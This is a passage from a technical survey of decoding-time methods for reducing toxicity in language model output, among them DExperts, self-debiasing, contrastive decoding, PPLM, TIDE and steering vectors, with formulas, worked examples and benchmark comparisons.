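| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 32.58 |
| Expert only | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.57 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 0.62 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.58 / 0.80 / 0.73 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.118 | 0.302 | 0.56 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 38.20 |
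| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.57 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 32.51 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.58 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 32.41 |

With large helpers, DExperts cut toxicity probability by three quarters. It raised perplexity by 27% and hardly changed diversity, whereas GeDi more than doubled perplexity. Helpers with 124 million parameters, about a sixth of the base model's size, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones, but the text was less fluent. When Liu and colleagues varied α between 1.0 and 2.2, lower toxicity came with gradually lower fluency.

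Human raters also compared DExperts with unsteered GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. Three raters judged each of 960 pairs of continuations, generated from 120 prompts. In each comparison, raters picked DExperts as less toxic more often than they picked the alternative. They picked it 10% more often than unsteered GPT-2 and found the two equally fluent. This gap is much smaller than the gap in toxicity probability, partly because raters saw a single continuation from each model rather than the worst of 25.

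DExperts needs only the base model's output scores, so Liu and colleagues could also test it on GPT-3 Ada, whose weights OpenAI had not released. They kept the helpers trained from GPT-2 and adjusted the scores of only the 100 most probable tokens, because OpenAI's service returned no others. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The helpers can be different models from the base model, but they must split text into the same tokens, because the formula adds scores token by token.

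DExperts can work with little training data. When each helper was trained on only 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, DExperts lowered average maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level on 1,000 prompts. This training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Larger datasets gave better results, but an operator with a few hundred examples of locally offensive language could still build a usable anti-expert.

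### Why the expert helps

Generating text from the expert alone barely reduced toxicity, and subtracting the anti-expert alone damaged fluency and diversity. The two work better together because an anti-expert trained on online comments differs from the base model in more than toxicity. Comments are short and informal and often address another reader, so subtracting the anti-expert alone penalises these features too.

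The expert corrects this because both helpers have learned the style of comments, and subtracting one's logits from the other's cancels that style out. With the base model in the expert's place, the new logit is (1 + α)z − αz⁻. Suppose the harmless word "you" has a logit of 1 under the base model and 2 under both comment-trained helpers, because commenters use it more. With α = 2 and no expert, its new logit is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, so it loses two points just for being typical of comments. With the expert, its logit stays at 1 + 2 × (2 − 2) = 1. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the expert's benefit to a more effective contrast.

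Their experiments on sentiment give another reason to include an expert. They took 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative and tried to steer the model towards positive text. Subtracting a model trained on negative film reviews produced positive continuations 4% of the time. Adding a model trained on positive reviews raised the rate to 36%. Steering away from one kind of text doesn't specify what should replace it. This matters less for toxicity, where almost any harmless continuation is acceptable.

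### Replacing the helpers with stored comments

*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) kept the DExperts formula but replaced the trained expert with a database of non-toxic comments and the trained anti-expert with a database of toxic ones. Each entry pairs a vector for the beginning of a comment with the token that came next. During generation, the program finds up to 1,024 entries in each database whose vectors are closest to that of the current text, and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution in which closer entries count more. An operator can cover a new slur by adding comments to a database, without training anything. *From One to Many* (2024) reused the method with the same number of nearest entries and α = 2.

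Pozzobon and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 Large test with a newer version of Perspective, rerunning DExperts and rescoring the old GeDi texts. Toxicity probability was 0.25 for unsteered GPT-2, 0.06 for GeDi, 0.02 for DExperts and 0.04 for Goodtriever. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to about 27 with either DExperts or Goodtriever. The older methods rank the same as in 2021, but DExperts now appears to remove 92% of toxicity probability instead of 75%. When Goodtriever used only its toxic database, perplexity rose to 38.5, which again shows that a non-toxic counterpart from the same domain helps.

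The newer scores can also be roughly compared with those for reward-augmented decoding, because Deng and Raffel's unsteered GPT-2 had nearly the same toxicity probability (25.7%). Reward-augmented decoding reduced it to 0.5% and raised perplexity by 21%, while DExperts reduced it to 2% and raised perplexity by 10%. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence.

### Self-debiasing: the model against itself

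*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) creates an anti-expert without any training by giving the base model a prompt that invites toxic text. At each step, the program runs the model once on the ordinary text and once with a sentence such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:" in front of it. A token that becomes more likely in the second run probably fits that description.

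For each token, let Δ be its ordinary probability minus its probability after the toxic prompt. If Δ is negative, the program multiplies the token's ordinary probability by exp(λΔ), where λ sets the steering strength; otherwise it leaves the probability alone. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. In their experiments, Schick and colleagues kept the multiplier at or above 0.01.

Suppose three tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the toxic prompt changes them to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Only the first token has a negative Δ (−0.1). With λ = 10, its multiplier is 0.37, and the new probabilities are 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. With λ = 50, its multiplier falls to the minimum, and the new probabilities are 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40. In both cases, the second and third tokens keep their 3 to 2 ratio.

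Schick and colleagues give two reasons not to ask for polite text directly, although that would be simpler. Language models of the time often misunderstood negation. Also, a text introduced with "The following text is not racist" usually has something to do with racism, so the instruction would shift the probability of every word towards that topic. Self-debiasing penalises only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely. It can also handle several descriptions at once by using the lowest Δ for each token, which takes one extra run per description.

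Because Δ is a difference between probabilities, the method barely suppresses tokens that remain improbable even under the toxic prompt. If that prompt raises a slur's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, Δ is only −0.0009, and even with λ = 100 the slur keeps 91% of its weight. DExperts does not share this weakness because it would respond to the tenfold ratio. Schick and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and rarely selects such tokens, so the weakness would matter more under random sampling.

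The method also assumes that the model can recognise toxic language. To test this, Schick and colleagues showed models 20,000 GPT-2 texts for each of six attributes, such as threats and profanity, and asked whether each text contained the attribute. They compared the models' probabilities for "Yes" and "No" with Perspective's labels. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while GPT-2 XL was 73% accurate and the 11-billion-parameter T5 model was 87% accurate. Self-debiasing may therefore work better with larger models.

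In the main experiment, GPT-2 XL generated one continuation for each of the 1,225 challenging prompts in RealToxicityPrompts while the program steered it away from all six attributes. The perplexities below measure how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, not how fluent its output was.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
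| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Ban on 403 words | 44.5% | not reported |
| Word ban and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | not reported |

At λ = 10, self-debiasing did about as well as the word ban, and combining the two did better than either alone. Self-debiasing was less effective when keywords such as "rude" and "hateful" replaced the full descriptions, with 36.9% of continuations still toxic at λ = 100. These rates come from a single continuation per prompt, so they are not comparable with toxicity probabilities over 25 samples.

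Human raters confirmed the improvement at λ = 100. On 100 of the prompts, they marked 39% of the unsteered continuations and 20% of the steered ones as toxic, while Perspective marked 69% and 31%. They also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent and coherent. But Schick and colleagues found that the method often penalised harmless words and left some outputs unchanged. When a prompt quoted a man swearing at a woman in a police report, GPT-2 XL repeated a death threat both without steering and with steering at λ = 10.

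### Contrastive decoding and layers within one model

Contrastive decoding began as a way to improve text by subtracting the logits of a weaker "amateur" model from those of a stronger "expert" model. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that first discards every token whose expert probability is below a set fraction of the highest one. It then scores each remaining token as (1 + β) times the expert's logit minus β times the amateur's. With the base model as the expert and a toxic model as the amateur, this is the same as the anti-expert-only version of DExperts.

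The choice of amateur model determines what the subtraction removes besides toxicity. *CARE* (2025) uses contrastive decoding as a baseline, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the expert and an uncensored copy of the same model as the amateur. The two versions share most of their style and knowledge, so subtracting the uncensored copy's scores should isolate the difference in safety training better than subtracting the scores of a model trained on web comments. But the operator has to run a second model as large as the first.

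Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, avoid the second model by comparing layers within the base model. Their method applies the output step, which normally follows the last layer, to the hidden states of earlier layers as well. Each layer then has its own prediction of the next token. The method selects three layers to compare with the last one:

- The "toxic layer" is the one where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request lie furthest apart.
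- The "safety layer" is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The "hallucination layer" is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer.

For each token, the program adds the probabilities from the toxic and hallucination layers and subtracts the probability from the safety layer. The result, B, serves as the anti-expert. The new score is log(E/B), where E is the last layer's probability, and the program considers only tokens whose E is at least a tenth of the highest E. Suppose two tokens pass this test. The first has an E of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 from the toxic, hallucination and safety layers, so B is 0.5 and E/B is 1. The second has an E of 0.4 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so B is 0.2 and E/B is 2. Their new probabilities are one third and two thirds, so the second token is now more likely than the first.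 As written, the formula fails when the safety layer's probability exceeds the sum of the other two, because a negative number has no logarithm.

The names of the layers are interpretations, because a large gap between a layer's hidden states for safe and unsafe answers shows that the layer distinguishes them, but not that it causes toxic text. The toxic layer was usually close to the output: layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Dong and colleagues therefore also tested a faster version that fixes the toxic layer in advance and doesn't need a pair of sample answers for each request.

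They measured how often models gave safe answers to harmful requests, many of them wrapped in text designed to bypass safety training. A refusal counts as a success. This differs from the goal of avoiding insults after a harmless prompt. The table gives averages over five kinds of test, as judged by a classifier, with a fluency score (higher is better).

| Model | Safe answers, unsteered | Sample answers per request | Fixed toxic layer | Fluency (same order) |
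|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.5% | 65.9% | 62.1% | 7.33 / 6.87 / 6.71 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.1% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 7.82 / 7.49 / 7.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 43.3% | 51.3% | 48.1% | 7.22 / 6.03 / 6.17 |

The gains are moderate, and fluency fell on all three models, although Dong and colleagues present fluency as a strength of the method. When the models received only the harmful question, the full method lowered the rate of safe answers from 90% to 88% on Llama and from 76% to 70% on Qwen2, but raised it from 47% to 56% on Mistral. The gains on Llama and Qwen2 therefore came entirely from the other tests. DINM, an existing method that edits the weights, reached 95% on Llama but reduced fluency more.

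### Toxicity of a kind missing from the training data

An anti-expert learns from examples, so it might miss forms of abuse that its examples do not contain. Shao and colleagues tested this with hate speech. For training, they used only texts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then tested models on prompts about these topics and on prompts about people with physical or mental disabilities, using Detoxify to grade 25 continuations of each prompt.

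The table gives their results for DExperts, with the unsteered value first in each cell. The last column is accuracy on MMLU with one worked example in the prompt.

| Base model | Toxicity probability, groups in training data | Toxicity probability, disability | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 17.5 → 18.1 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.36 | 7.5 → 10.6 | 40.9% → 37.8% |
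| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.60 | 0.84 → 0.59 | 16.7 → 26.7 | 34.1% → 35.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.56 → 0.25 | 10.7 → 28.2 | 39.3% → 36.8% |

On three of the four models, DExperts reduced toxicity about disability by at least as large a proportion as toxicity about the other groups. On GPT-2 XL, the proportion was nearly as large. The anti-expert seems to have learned something about hostile language in general. Shao and colleagues caution that they held out a category of toxicity but did not test a different kind of source, such as private messages instead of public posts.

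The reductions are much smaller than those Liu and colleagues reported. On GPT-2 XL, toxicity probability fell by only 11%, and on Falcon it halved while perplexity more than doubled. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since they are statements about social groups and many are hateful. The two studies also used different classifiers and trained the helpers on different data. All four base models date from 2023 or earlier, so the test gives little indication of how DExperts would perform on Llama 3.1 or Qwen3.

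### Using subtraction to write training data

Shao and colleagues' own method uses contrastive decoding to prepare training data. A Qwen2.5 model rewrites hateful texts in milder language while the program subtracts the scores of a small toxic model. The model that needs detoxifying is then retrained on the rewritten texts. The toxic model has to run only while these texts are being produced, but the procedure changes the retrained model's weights, so it is not in-decoding steering.

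*UniDetox* (2025) offers a mathematical reason why such retraining works. Its method samples texts that are more likely under the base model than under a toxic version of it. Let τ be the toxic version's weights minus the base model's weights, and let g(x) be the gradient of log P(x), the direction in which changing the base model's weights most increases the probability of text x. If τ is small, then

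log P_base(x) − log P_toxic(x) ≈ −τ · g(x)

The texts with the highest contrastive scores are therefore those whose gradients point most strongly away from τ. Retraining on a text moves the weights along its gradient, so retraining on these texts has an effect similar to subtracting τ from the weights.

For the rewriting step, Shao and colleagues softened the subtraction because the ordinary version often lost the meaning of the original text. Their program measures how much the two models' predictions differ at each token and converts this distance, δ, into a strength of ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)). The strength is 0.09 when δ is 0.1 and 0.41 when δ is 1. The strength determines how many tokens the program penalises and by how much. Only tokens that the toxic model favours lose score.

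Retraining GPT-2 XL on 640 rewritten texts lowered its toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18 for the groups in the training data and from 0.40 to 0.19 for disability. (The abstract gives the starting value as 0.42, which is UniDetox's result in the main table.) The diversity of its output, measured by Dist-2, also fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The subtraction accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity in a simpler setup with one rewrite per text, where a rewriting prompt alone lowered toxicity probability for the training groups only to 0.48 and adding the softened subtraction lowered it to 0.26.

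The softened version was not always better than ordinary contrastive decoding. When Llama-2-7B was retrained on texts from ordinary contrastive decoding, its toxicity probabilities were 0.15 and 0.16 for the two kinds of prompt, compared with 0.16 and 0.18 for the softened version, and its perplexity was also lower. For Falcon-7B, the softened version was clearly better, with toxicity probabilities of 0.13 and 0.15 compared with 0.20 and 0.29. The size of the rewriting model also mattered. When the rewriter had 7 billion parameters, subtracting the scores of a 0.5-billion-parameter toxic model made almost no difference.

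## Changing hidden states by gradient search at each token

The methods described so far change the logits but not the hidden states that produce them. Changing the hidden states is harder because each one holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them to raise. If a toxicity classifier takes hidden states as its input, the gradient of its output for a particular text shows how much raising each number slightly would change that output. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method based on this idea that computes new gradients for every token it generates.

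### One PPLM step

PPLM edits vectors that the model has stored for the text so far. In each layer, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the hidden state at every position. A later position uses the keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds up the values using those weights. Programs store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Later tokens have access to the earlier text only through these vectors, so editing them changes how the model continues, even though the words stay the same.

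The classifier is a single layer with about a thousand weights. Its input is the average of the model's final hidden states over the text. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues trained it on comments from a Jigsaw dataset and used it to steer GPT-2 Medium. At each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the next-token probabilities from the stored keys and values.
2. It looks one token ahead by feeding the model a blend of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and obtains the hidden state that would follow.
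3. It includes this state in the average and runs the classifier, which returns the probability that the text is non-toxic.
4. It traces the gradient of the logarithm of that probability back through the layers to every stored key and value.
5. It moves the keys and values slightly along the gradient and starts again from step 1.

After three to ten rounds, the program computes the next-token probabilities once more and samples a token. It uses a blend in step 2 because a tiny change in the keys would usually leave a sampled token the same, which would break the chain of derivatives. The blend is only an approximation, since the average of the vectors for "star" and "pig" does not represent any word.

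Let H stand for the stored keys and values, ΔH for the change made to them so far, and a for "the text is non-toxic". Each round applies

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

The steering strength α sets the size of the step, and γ controls how much the program evens out steep and shallow gradients. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues used ten rounds with α = 0.02 and γ = 1, which makes every step the same length however steep the gradient is. If the gradient had only two components, 3 and 4, its length would be 5, and the step would be 0.02 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.012, 0.016). The program rescales each layer's gradient separately.

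The score of a one-layer, two-class classifier rises fastest in the same direction for every text. PPLM's changes still differ from text to text because it traces the gradient back through all the language model's layers, and how those layers respond depends on the words they are processing.

### Keeping the text close to the base model

Without safeguards, this search finds hidden states that score well on the classifier but produce nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions, which measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. The program subtracts 0.01 times this divergence from log p(a) before taking the gradient, so a large shift in the distribution helps only if it raises the classifier's score by more than the penalty.

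The second safeguard mixes the two distributions just before sampling:

new P(x) ∝ P_steered(x)^0.9 × P_original(x)^0.1

Suppose steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9. After mixing they are 0.13 and 0.87, so mixing keeps most of the change. Mixing has a larger effect on tokens to which the original model gives a very low probability. If a token's original probability is one in a million, the second factor multiplies its weight by 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the token that started at 0.4. Dathathri and colleagues also sampled only from the ten most probable tokens.

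### PPLM's own results

The topic experiments show that changing hidden states can steer text in ways that changing logits cannot. Dathathri and colleagues replaced the classifier with a list of words about a topic, such as science, and used the gradient to raise the total probability of those words. Human annotators judged 47% of the texts to be on topic, compared with 11% without steering. Multiplying the listed words' probabilities by 11, without changing the hidden states, gave 36%. The gradient also made related words more likely. In one science text, "question" and "philosophers", which were not on the list, appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

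Gradient search was less impressive with a trained classifier, which is also what detoxification uses. In steering toward positive or negative sentiment, it raised the share of texts with the right sentiment from 19% to 40%, but annotators' average fluency rating fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5. Generating ten unsteered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest did about as well, at 42%, without reducing fluency. Using both methods together raised the share to 74%.

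For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues used the gradient without this selection step. They generated 50 texts for each of 13 prompts, and four volunteers labelled the texts as toxic or not. Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, strings of near-gibberish that an optimisation program built to make GPT-2 produce racist text. On these, steering cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%. The other three prompts were names of ethnic or religious groups. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

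The large drop in toxicity on the triggers may overstate how well the method works. An optimised trigger depends on the exact numbers inside the model, so a modest change to the stored keys and values might disable it even if the change had little to do with toxicity.

### Why a later test found almost no effect

When Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large, toxicity hardly changed and the text became less fluent. They had retrained the classifier for the larger model and tried several settings on 20 non-toxic prompts before choosing ten rounds with a step size of 0.20. That step size was ten times the original, so weak steering probably doesn't explain the small change in toxicity.

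In an earlier study, by contrast, Gehman and colleagues found PPLM among the most effective methods they tried on GPT-2 when the prompts were toxic. They drew ten continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of the usual 25, which by itself lowers the measured toxicity. But the kind of prompt probably matters too, since Liu and colleagues used only non-toxic prompts, while PPLM's own success came on triggers full of slurs.

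The formula may help explain this pattern. For a classifier of this kind, the gradient of log p(a) is proportional to 1 − p(a). This factor is 0.5 when the classifier gives a text a 50% chance of being non-toxic, but only 0.01 for a harmless prompt with a 99% chance. The divergence penalty does not shrink in the same way, so it has far more influence on the direction of the step on harmless prompts. Rescaling the gradient restores the length of the step but not its direction.

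PPLM is also limited because its classifier averages over the whole text and looks only one token ahead. After a ten-token prompt, the new token makes up only about a tenth of the classifier's input, so a sentence can head towards an insult for several words before the average changes much.

PPLM was also weak at steering sentiment. When Liu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 Large more positive on neutral prompts, the share of positive texts rose only from 50% to 53%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 142. They had not tuned the settings for this task because each trial took too long. With ten rounds for each of 20 tokens, PPLM must compute 200 gradients per continuation, one after another. In their test, it took about 270 times as long as unsteered generation.

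*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) presents HDMI, a later gradient method that takes its gradient from the model's own output instead of a classifier. A lookahead version uses the same kind of blended token vectors as PPLM to make words chosen by the user more likely in the next few tokens. To use it against toxicity, an operator would have to express the goal as a set of words, so it would share the limits of word lists.

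### Estimating the gradient without derivatives

PPLM needs the derivatives of the classifier's score with respect to the model's hidden states, so it cannot use a classifier such as Perspective, which only returns a score for a finished text. TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, uses trial and error instead of these derivatives. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer, and observes how the toxicity of the resulting continuation changes.

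Let X be the table of prompt embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from it. The program draws N tables of random numbers, U₁ to U_N, with the same shape as X, and estimates the gradient as

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the trial changes. It then moves X a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g.

Suppose X holds only two numbers, the current continuation scores 0.80, and μ is 0.1. A trial change along (1, −1) lowers the score to 0.70, and one along (0.5, 1) raises it to 0.85. The bracketed terms are −1 and 0.5, so g is the average of (−1, 1) and (0.25, 0.5), which is about (−0.38, 0.75). Moving against g raises the first number and lowers the second, as the trial that lowered the score did.

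Each round requires N + 1 complete continuations, one from the current embeddings and N from altered copies. N was 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 8 for the other three models. The program stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds. On the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it averaged 3.15 rounds per prompt for Llama (about 54 continuations) and 1.63 for Qwen3-4B (about 15 continuations).

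TIDE is a borderline case of in-decoding steering. It changes the representation of the input, as pre-decoding methods do, and evaluates finished continuations, as post-decoding methods do, but leaves token sampling unchanged. It still affects the text by the same route as PPLM, because changing the embeddings changes the keys and values at every prompt position. The changes are too small to turn one word into another, and converting the final embeddings back into tokens always recovered the original prompt.

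The table compares TIDE with reward-augmented decoding on 1,199 challenging prompts. For reward-augmented decoding, it uses the setting with perplexity closest to TIDE's. The first three columns of results give average maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, both measured with Perspective, and perplexity. The last column gives average maximum toxicity measured with Detoxify.

| Base model | Unsteered | Reward-augmented decoding | TIDE | Detoxify: reward-augmented / TIDE |
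|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 / 61.7% / 3.5 | 0.194 / 9.8% / 5.2 | 0.184 / 6.0% / 5.2 | 0.127 / 0.123 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 / 29.5% / 4.3 | 0.275 / 20.2% / 4.4 | 0.144 / 0.3% / 4.2 | 0.237 / 0.091 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.547 / 58.8% / 3.4 | 0.206 / 12.1% / 4.3 | 0.151 / 0.2% / 4.6 | 0.145 / 0.112 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 / 63.9% / 4.1 | 0.209 / 12.0% / 5.5 | 0.156 / 0.3% / 5.5 | 0.121 / 0.114 |

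These figures come from three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model almost always chooses its most probable token. They are therefore not comparable with earlier results from 25 varied samples. The low temperature also put some competing methods at a disadvantage. SASA had worked well on the instruction-trained Llama 3.1, but on the base version it lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.572 to 0.546 at β = 500, because its adjustments were too small to change the model's choice when one token was far more probable than the rest.

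TIDE's toxicity probabilities are close to zero partly because of its stopping rule. It keeps searching until Perspective's score drops below 0.5, and the experiment then uses Perspective to count the scores above 0.5. In the Detoxify column, which is a fairer test, TIDE clearly beats reward-augmented decoding on Qwen3 and leads by less on Gemma 2, but the two methods are nearly level on Llama and GPT-2. On Llama, reward-augmented decoding even had the lower mean toxicity under Perspective, 0.150 compared with 0.164.

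It is also unclear how much the estimated gradient contributes. A ten-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B has 40,960 adjustable numbers, and TIDE tests 16 random directions. Even if toxicity varied smoothly, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* suggests that a rough direction is good enough. Alternatively, almost any small change to the prompt may produce a different continuation, and most of the reduction in toxicity may come from the stopping rule, which accepts the first continuation that passes. A comparison with purely random steps could separate these explanations, but the baselines do not include such a test.

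At a temperature of 1, scores vary so much between draws that the program has to average the scores of eight continuations for each evaluation, or 72 continuations per round. With this addition, TIDE reduced toxicity probability over 25 continuations from 64% to zero on Qwen3-4B, while perplexity rose only from 7.6 to 7.9. On GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability fell from 99% to zero, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 7.7 to 14.0.

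### The price of a separate search

A method that runs a new search for each text can search longer on harder prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B at the low temperature, TIDE took a median of 3.25 seconds on the challenging prompts, but a minority of difficult ones raised the average to 9 seconds. Reward-augmented decoding averaged one second. TIDE also runs at least one round on prompts that would have led to harmless text anyway, and neither TIDE nor PPLM can reuse what it finds for one prompt on the next.

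Another use of gradients is to build a steering vector, a direction to add to the hidden states. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find the tokens that most influence the model's preference for a good answer over a bad one, then derives steering vectors for each layer from those tokens. The paper reports a 13% gain in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness rather than toxicity. Applying a fixed direction takes one vector addition per chosen layer and token, with no search during generation, but the direction does not adapt to the text.

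## Finding a toxicity direction and adding it to hidden states

PPLM computes a new change to the hidden states at every token. An operator can instead compute one steering vector in advance from examples of toxic and non-toxic text and add it to the hidden states for every prompt.

### The difference in means

To find the vector, the operator runs pairs of texts through the model, one toxic and one not, and records a hidden state for each text at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference within the pairs:

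v = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where n is the number of pairs, h⁺ the state of a non-toxic text and h⁻ the state of a toxic one. Averaging each group separately and subtracting one average from the other gives the same result. In the most common version, the program then replaces the state h at that layer, for every token it generates, with

h′ = h + αv

Suppose hidden states hold only two numbers and there are two pairs of texts. The toxic texts have the states (1.8, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.6), which average (1.4, 0.8). Their polite counterparts have the states (0.9, 1.7) and (0.3, 1.1), which average (0.6, 1.4). The steering vector is the polite average minus the toxic average, or (−0.8, 0.6). The differences for the individual pairs are (−0.9, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.5), so neither pair alone gives exactly this vector.

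A toxic text and a non-toxic text usually differ in other ways too, such as topic. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of differences that vary from pair to pair, but it can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every toxic text came from a web forum and every non-toxic one from an encyclopaedia, v would also point from forum style towards encyclopaedia style. An anti-expert trained on web comments has the same problem. One way to limit it is to pair each toxic text with a polite rewrite of itself.

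### From hidden state to logits

At the last layer, a little algebra shows what the vector does. Let U be the table of all the token vectors uᵢ, so that the logits are Uh. Ignoring the final rescaling of h,

U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv

The first term is the original logits. The second does not depend on h, so it adds the same amount to a given token's logit regardless of the text.

Suppose the vocabulary has one toxic and one harmless token, and U is the identity matrix, so the logits equal the hidden state. With h = (2, 1), the toxic token has a probability of 73%. Adding the vector from above with α = 2 gives (2, 1) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2), and the toxic token's probability falls to 14%. The vector subtracts 1.6 from the toxic token's logit and adds 1.2 to the harmless one's at every step, so steering at the last layer is equivalent to a word list with a fixed penalty or bonus for each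 token. If the toxic token's logit had been 5 instead of 2, the same vector would have lowered its probability only from 98% to 77%.

When the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, the later layers respond to it as well. If F(h) is everything they add to the state, the logits change by

αUv + U[F(h + αv) − F(h)]

The first part is the same fixed bonus or penalty, and the second depends on the text. Suppose a later layer adds 3 × max(0, h₁ − 1) to the toxic token's logit, where h₁ is the first number in the state. With h = (2, 1), this raises the logit from 2 to 5. Steering lowers h₁ to 0.4, so the later layer adds nothing, and the logit drops from 5 to 0.4. The toxic token's probability falls from 98% to 14%, compared with 77% when the vector is added only at the last layer. With h = (0.5, 1), the later layer adds nothing with or without steering, so the logit drops by only 1.6. The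 same vector can therefore have a stronger effect where later layers would otherwise have promoted a toxic word. Real layers are far more complicated, and when the state is altered, they can also undo the change or disturb something unrelated.

### Adding a vector or projecting it out

An alternative to adding v is to measure how far the state extends along it and remove exactly that much. With v scaled to a length of 1, the rule is

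h′ = h − (h · v)v

The example vector v already has length 1. For h = (2, 1), the product h · v is −1, so projection gives (1.2, 1.6) and lowers the toxic token's probability from 73% to 40%. The state (3, 4) has no component along v, so projection does not change it, but adding 2v moves it to (1.4, 5.2).

Projection needs no steering strength, but it removes the hidden state's component along the toxicity direction even when that component points away from toxicity. Addition instead pushes the state towards one side. For example, projection moves the state (0, 2) to (0.96, 1.28), which raises the toxic token's probability from 12% to 42%.

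*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that addition does not account for how much of the target behaviour is already present, so the same α can lead to different behaviour in different contexts.

### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that a steering vector can be made from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, activation addition, pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts one prompt's hidden states from the other's at one layer, position by position. It multiplies the differences by a coefficient and adds them to the hidden states at the beginning of the user's prompt. Attention then carries the change to later tokens.

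The method changed the topic of a text much more than its toxicity. When a vector contrasting "weddings" with an empty prompt was added at the best layer, GPT-2 XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its texts, up from about 2%. On random samples of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, fell from 0.134 to 0.112 on Perspective's scale, while perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

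Turner and colleagues claim the best detoxification results of their time, but they took most of the competing figures from other papers. Those papers had sampled from the full distribution, while Turner and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.3 and a repetition penalty. Their comparison with the unsteered models is more trustworthy, and it showed toxicity reductions of 16% and 5%.

### Contrastive activation addition

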